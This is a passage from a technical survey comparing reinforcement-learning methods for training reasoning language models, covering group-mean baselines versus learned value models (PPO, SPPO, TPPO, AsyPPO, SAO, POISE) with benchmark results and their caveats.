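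*Aryabhata 2* (May 2026), a model for Indian entrance examinations, started from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and trained only 0.15% of its parameters. Its training used DAPO's wider upper clipping bound, subtracted the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation, and masked truncated responses. The group size grew from 8 to 128 over about 6,000 steps, and the largest groups were reserved for problems that the original model had failed in all four attempts.

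*Vero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses GSPO with a higher upper clipping bound and no KL penalty. *SignalReasoner* (2026) compared algorithms on 3-billion-parameter models and found that rewards rose faster and more smoothly with GSPO and the related method GMPO than with GRPO. *BioAlchemy* (2026) calls its method GRPO, a name now used for methods that share little more than a group-mean baseline, but it uses DAPO's clipping bounds, averages over tokens and does not normalise advantages.

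| | Ratio computed per | Distance of clipping bounds from 1 (lower / upper) | Divides by group standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | token | 0.6 / 1.5 to 4 | yes |
| Motif Technologies | response | 0.28 / 0.40 | yes |
| *Aryabhata 2* | token | wider above than below | no |
| *BioAlchemy* | token | 0.2 / 0.28 | no |

The recipes in these documents all use a wider upper clipping bound, and most drop the KL penalty and select prompts of medium difficulty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the KL penalty, at a strength that varies by subject. These documents are too few to establish what is usual, and large developers that publish less may train differently. A component's presence in a successful recipe is weak evidence that it helps, since developers seldom report what happens when they remove it.

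### Qwen models and small benchmarks

DAPO, *Part I* and Lian's comparison all used Qwen models, as did most of the experiments in earlier sections. Qwen's base models are already unusually good at mathematics, and the Dr. GRPO run showed that some of what looks like learning in such a model is recovery of skills it already had. An algorithm that recovers those skills quickly is not necessarily better at teaching new ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply to other model families.

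There is less evidence from other models, but most of it agrees. Numerical mismatch also damaged training in Meta's runs on Llama-4 Scout and Microsoft's runs on its own base model. Park and colleagues found that clipping lowered entropy in Llama and Olmo models as well as in Qwen. The size of an effect varies more between models than its direction does. In Shah and colleagues' tests, moving the KL penalty into the reward helped Qwen most on science questions and Llama most on mathematics.

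The choice of benchmark adds another uncertainty. Many papers average several tests with equal weight, so AIME's 30 problems count as much as 500 from MATH. In an average over six benchmarks, solving one more AIME problem adds 0.6 points, the same as solving 17 more MATH problems. Several differences between methods in earlier sections are about that size.

Larger test sets drawn from the training distribution avoid this problem but can hide overfitting. *DAPO* found that the final reward on its training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on other problems. In small-batch runs, Khatri and colleagues saw accuracy stall on outside benchmarks while it was still rising on the held-out Polaris problems. A higher fitted ceiling therefore does not guarantee a better model in use.

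Settings can fail to carry over even between versions of the same model. Motif Technologies tuned its settings on an intermediate pretrained checkpoint to save compute, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by about 18%. The same settings did not improve the fine-tuned version of the model and in some cases made it worse.

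## When a learned value model does better

Most of the recipes in the previous section used the group mean as their baseline, but since 2025 several teams have gone back to training a value model. A value model can supply a baseline for a whole prompt, as the group mean does, and it can also give different credit to different tokens in a response, which the group mean cannot do. Getting the baseline right is much easier than getting the credit for each token right.

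### A baseline without a group

A baseline does not need to be very accurate. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the value model predicts $v$, the average squared advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-v)^2] = p(1-p) + (v-p)^2.$$

When the mean of the other $G-1$ responses serves as the baseline, the last term averages $p(1-p)/(G-1)$. A value model therefore does as well as a group of eight if its squared error is one seventh of the reward's variance. That is an error of 0.19 on a prompt the policy solves half the time, or 0.11 on one it solves 90% of the time.

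A value model this good frees seven of every eight responses for other prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, work out what this gains. For a batch of $N$ responses, with $G$ to each prompt and a baseline fixed in advance, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{N}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{G}{N}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}.$$

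$\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the variation among responses to the same prompt, and $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the variation of the expected gradient from prompt to prompt. Going from one response per prompt to eight raises the total by 64% if the variation within prompts is ten times the variation between them, but by only 14% if it is fifty times as large.

Choi and colleagues measured how repeating prompts affects gradient noise in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Eight responses per prompt gave noisier gradients than one, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several subjects than when all were mathematics. Both setups used accurate baselines computed beforehand from eight extra responses per prompt. The test therefore shows how much noise repeating prompts adds, but not whether a learned baseline is good enough to avoid that noise.

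POISE needs almost no extra computation to get its baseline. A linear regression predicts the expected reward from the policy's internal states, which the policy computes anyway, and the entropy of its tokens. To keep each baseline independent of the response it is applied to, POISE samples two responses per prompt and computes the baseline for each from the internal states of the other. In a test on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, this version reached 50.1%, while a version that used each response's own states reached 40.7%.

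In the main comparison, every method had the same compute budget and was trained on 92,000 prompts from six domains, including mathematics, programming and reading tables. The figures are averages over 17 benchmarks.

| | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4% | 48.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1% | 49.9% |

With two responses per prompt, RLOO's baseline for each response is just the other response's reward, the noisiest possible group baseline. RLOO still tied with DAPO, which supports the argument for more prompts. POISE's lead is small but appears on both models. That lead may depend on mixing subjects, because DAPO was slightly ahead on both mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B.

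*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate value network but gives it only the prompt as input. The network predicts the chance of success once, and every token in the response gets the reward minus that prediction as its advantage. The experiments used models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
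|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96% | 52.49% |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 44.06% | 56.44% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 47.08% | 57.44% |
| SPPO, one response per prompt | 48.06% | 58.11% |
| SPPO with a 1.5B value model | – | 58.56% |

SPPO and GRPO are practically tied. SPPO leads by 0.98 points with the smaller policy, but 0.83 of those points come from AIME 2024, where the difference is little more than one problem in 30. With the larger policy, the entire lead comes from AIME 2024.

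Even with equal results, SPPO would be preferable if it needed less time or memory. *SPPO* reports a speed-up of 5.9 times over GRPO, but some of that comes from updating the policy after fewer responses, which GRPO could also do by putting fewer prompts in each batch. The memory result is more convincing. Peak use was 91.5% of the available memory with a full-size value model, 85.7% for GRPO and 78.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter value model. Memory use is therefore a weak objection to a value model that only estimates how hard a prompt is.

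### Credit within a response

Most steps in a solution barely change the chance of success, so value-model errors that are harmless in a baseline can hide the few steps that matter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *TPPO* whether PPO's value model gets even the direction of these changes right. They estimated the true value at nine points in each response by sampling 128 continuations from each point. The value model for an 8-billion-parameter policy predicted the direction correctly 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than a coin flip. In one response, the policy wrongly stated that an equation had only one solution, and the chance of success fell by 0.99 while the value model's prediction rose by 0.04.

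*SPPO* describes a related "tail effect", in which the value model separates right responses from wrong ones only near the end, where the advantage of a right response then shrinks to zero. The fault is that this separation comes too long after the decisive step. Even with a perfect value model, the advantage would shrink to zero once success was certain, because the remaining tokens should get no credit.

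The harm from the value model's errors depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 1, they add noise but no bias. At the usual 0.95, the advantages of most tokens in a long response consist almost entirely of changes in the value model's predictions, and the model gets those changes wrong. A comparison that leaves PPO at 0.95 therefore mostly measures the effect of a bad setting.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B, as DAPO did, and used plain PPO with $\lambda$ tuned to 1, clipping at 0.2 and no KL penalty. The resulting model beat the one DeepSeek trained from the same base model on AIME 2024, MATH and the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, after a tenth as many training steps.

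This shows that PPO can train a strong reasoning model, but not that it is better than GRPO. The two projects used different training data, and the number of steps is a poor measure of compute when batch sizes may differ. PPO did not reduce sampling here, since each step used 64 responses to each of 128 prompts. Hu and colleagues also updated the value model 12 times for every policy update. The extra updates help the value model keep up with the policy but take more compute.

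ByteDance's VAPO makes $\lambda$ depend on the length $T$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}, \qquad \lambda^T \approx e^{-1/\alpha}.$$

The final reward therefore reaches the first token with about the same weight regardless of response length. With $\alpha = 1.5$, a value used in later experiments on software agents, the weight is 0.51. VAPO also needed the two fixes from Yuan and colleagues: training the value model in advance and using $\lambda = 1$ for its targets.

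VAPO reported 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with DAPO's 50% from the same pretrained model. The lead is large, but the two recipes also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the value model contributed. Other teams have not had as much success with VAPO. In the *TPPO* experiments, it did worse than plain PPO on a 4-billion-parameter model and about the same on an 8-billion-parameter one.

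### Learning the changes directly

TPPO redesigns the value model to follow changes in value. With rewards of 1 and 0, the value is the probability of ending up right, and each new token is evidence about that outcome. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, \text{right})}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose the policy has an even chance of success and writes a token that is twice as common in correct continuations as in incorrect ones. The odds of success double from 1 to 2, so the value rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Another such token raises it to 0.8.

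TPPO's value model outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. This probably makes sudden changes in the probability easier to learn, though it does not let the model represent anything new, since any sequence of values between 0 and 1 can be written as such a sum. After a fatal mistake, an ordinary value model must output a low value at every later token, whereas in TPPO one large negative number lowers the probability for all later tokens. TPPO also trains the value model with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, instead of squared error.

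The *TPPO* experiments used about 30,000 Polaris problems with eight responses per prompt. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| SPPO | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

GRPO, PPO and SPPO finished within about a point of one another on both models. TPPO was six to seven points ahead of GRPO. With only one response per prompt, TPPO reached 44.9% on the larger model, compared with 37.4% for PPO. TPPO also beat PPO with $\lambda$ set to 1, 0.95 and 0, so its lead over PPO does not come from a bad choice of $\lambda$. On programming tasks with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, TPPO averaged seven points higher than PPO, but that test did not include GRPO.

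The reason TPPO does so well is less clear. When the experimenters trained different value models for the same fixed policy, TPPO's value model got the direction of the clearer changes right 53.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for an ordinary value model trained with cross-entropy. This small difference hardly explains a gain of seven points in accuracy, though the gap between the value models widened to between five and seven points during full training.

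*TPPO* also reports that its advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is the reward minus the value, which has the correct sign whenever the value is between 0 and 1. TPPO's values are always in that range, but an ordinary value model can predict numbers outside it. Some of TPPO's benefit may therefore come from keeping the values in range. This cannot explain all of the benefit, because PPO with cross-entropy also keeps its values in range, and it beat plain PPO but not TPPO.

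### Smaller value models

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) tests token-level value models much smaller than the policy. A single value model with 0.6 billion parameters improved an 8-billion-parameter policy, but less than a full-size value model did. Adding a second small value model and averaging the two predictions barely helped, because both models started from the same pretrained weights and learned nearly the same thing from the same data. The paper's method, AsyPPO, therefore trains each value model on a different half of the responses to every prompt.

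In AsyPPO, two value models with 1.7 billion parameters each were enough to guide a 14-billion-parameter policy. The method reduced peak memory by 20% compared with ordinary PPO and shortened training steps of roughly 800 seconds by about 20 seconds. Liu and colleagues report gains over PPO of more than 6% on a 4-billion-parameter policy and about 3% on 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies.

AsyPPO can also drop the policy gradient at tokens where the two value models agree most closely, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn from them. In one test with heavy reuse of samples, dropping the 20% of tokens with the closest agreement added about six points, so the full method's gains are not all due to better values. AsyPPO saves memory, but it still needs a group of responses to each prompt because it splits them.

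### Long tasks with tools

Groups are most awkward for *agents*, models that work through a task over many turns by running commands and reading the results. In the software-repair runs of *Li²SAO* (2026), a single attempt could take up to 300 turns and an hour.

Sampling takes most of the time in this kind of training. *PEARL* (2026) reports that sampling took 81.8% of the time in a Qwen3-8B run on software repair, even with four times as many processors for sampling as for training. This weakens the objection that value models take too much compute. Even if a value model doubled the time spent on everything else, the run would take only about 18% longer.

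With a group, by contrast, the trainer has to wait for every attempt to finish before it can compute their advantages. If one attempt in ten is very slow, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one slow attempt. In an asynchronous system, the policy keeps changing while the finished attempts wait, so they become more off-policy.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore train on one attempt per prompt, with a value model. Their method, SAO, also removes the gradient of any token whose probability has moved too far in either direction from its probability under the sampler, whatever the sign of the advantage. SAO updates the value model twice for each policy update and freezes the value model's attention layers, which had caused very large gradients.

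Tool use also makes advantages harder to calculate, because an attempt alternates between the policy's tokens and text that the tools return. SAO skips the returned text and compares the value at the end of one action with the value at the start of the next. Hou and colleagues say that this filters out the randomness of the environment, but it can do so only partly, because the value at the start of the next action still depends on what the tool returned.

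The experiment compared SAO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had first been fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems using Python. Each batch held 128 responses, with one response to each of 128 prompts under SAO and eight responses to each of 16 prompts under GRPO.

| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO (collapsed at about step 160) | 84.2% | 54.8% |
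| VAPO (collapsed at about step 90) | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| GRPO with SAO's token mask | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| One response, average of recent rewards as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| SAO, one value update per batch | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |

Most of SAO's improvement over plain GRPO comes from the mask, which accounts for 16 of the 20 points on BeyondAIME. SAO leads GRPO with the same mask by about four points on each of four mathematics benchmarks. This lead appeared only after about 400 steps, so a short experiment would not have shown it. It also depends on updating the value model often enough as the policy changes. With one value update per batch instead of two, SAO scored slightly below masked GRPO on BeyondAIME.

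Sampling one response per prompt does not help without a good baseline. Training with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt as the baseline barely changed the model's performance.

On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the model solved 29.8% after training with SAO and 27.0% after training with masked GRPO, up from 23.0% before training. The difference between the two methods is 14 problems, about one standard error if the scores are independent. Both runs used the same number of responses but not the same total compute, since SAO also trained a value model before and during the run. Hou and colleagues report no repeated training runs and warn that their findings may not hold for smaller models or shorter tasks.

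SAO also provides some of the best evidence for token-level credit. When Hou and colleagues gave all tokens in a turn the same advantage, accuracy on BeyondAIME after 400 steps was at most 62.8%, compared with 66.8% when each token had its own. In *SPPO*, by contrast, one advantage for the whole response beat PPO's separate ones. These results can both be right, because an attempt with many tool calls has more points where the outcome can change than a single written solution does, and SAO's value model had much more training than one in a standard PPO setup.

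### What Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai, where two of SAO's developers were interns, adopted the method for GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, earlier GLM models had used GRPO. Z.ai switched to PPO with a value model because GLM-5.2's tasks were so long that it divided attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average.

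When attempts are divided into pieces, a trainer could still use a group baseline by comparing the final results of whole attempts and giving every piece the advantage of the attempt it came from. But a baseline for the original prompt is a poor estimate for a piece that starts hours into the work, when the attempt may already be nearly finished or beyond saving. A value model can estimate the chance of success from the text at the start of each piece.

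Z.ai kept the method for its next model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes training on single attempts, again divided into segments, and SiliconANGLE also names SAO as part of the training software. Using the method for two generations suggests that it works at scale, though Z.ai could have had other reasons to keep it, such as simpler asynchronous training. Developers have not settled on one method, since Microsoft AI chose a group baseline for MAI-Thinking-1 in the same month as GLM-5.2.

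### Which approach suits which task

For mathematics problems that a model answers in a single response, the group mean is still the sensible default. PPO with a suitable $\lambda$ performs about as well but requires another large network and more tuning. Only the TPPO result clearly favors a learned value model, and it comes from a single team.

The case for a learned baseline for the whole prompt is stronger when training mixes many subjects, because the responses otherwise needed to estimate the baseline can go to other prompts. POISE's gains of one to two points at equal compute are modest, but the method adds almost no computation. A small value model that reads only the prompt also needs little compute, but so far it has only matched GRPO.

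The case for a full token-level value model is strongest for long tasks with tools, where sampling takes most of the compute and sampling in groups causes delays. This case depends on developers training the value model in advance and updating it often enough to keep up with the policy. The controlled evidence still comes mainly from one 30-billion-parameter model.

A live service usually gets one reaction to one response, so there is no group to average. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed twice during training. An average over the last 128 rewards adapted slowly, because it still contained rewards from the old preference. The value model recovered faster after each change and reached higher rewards.
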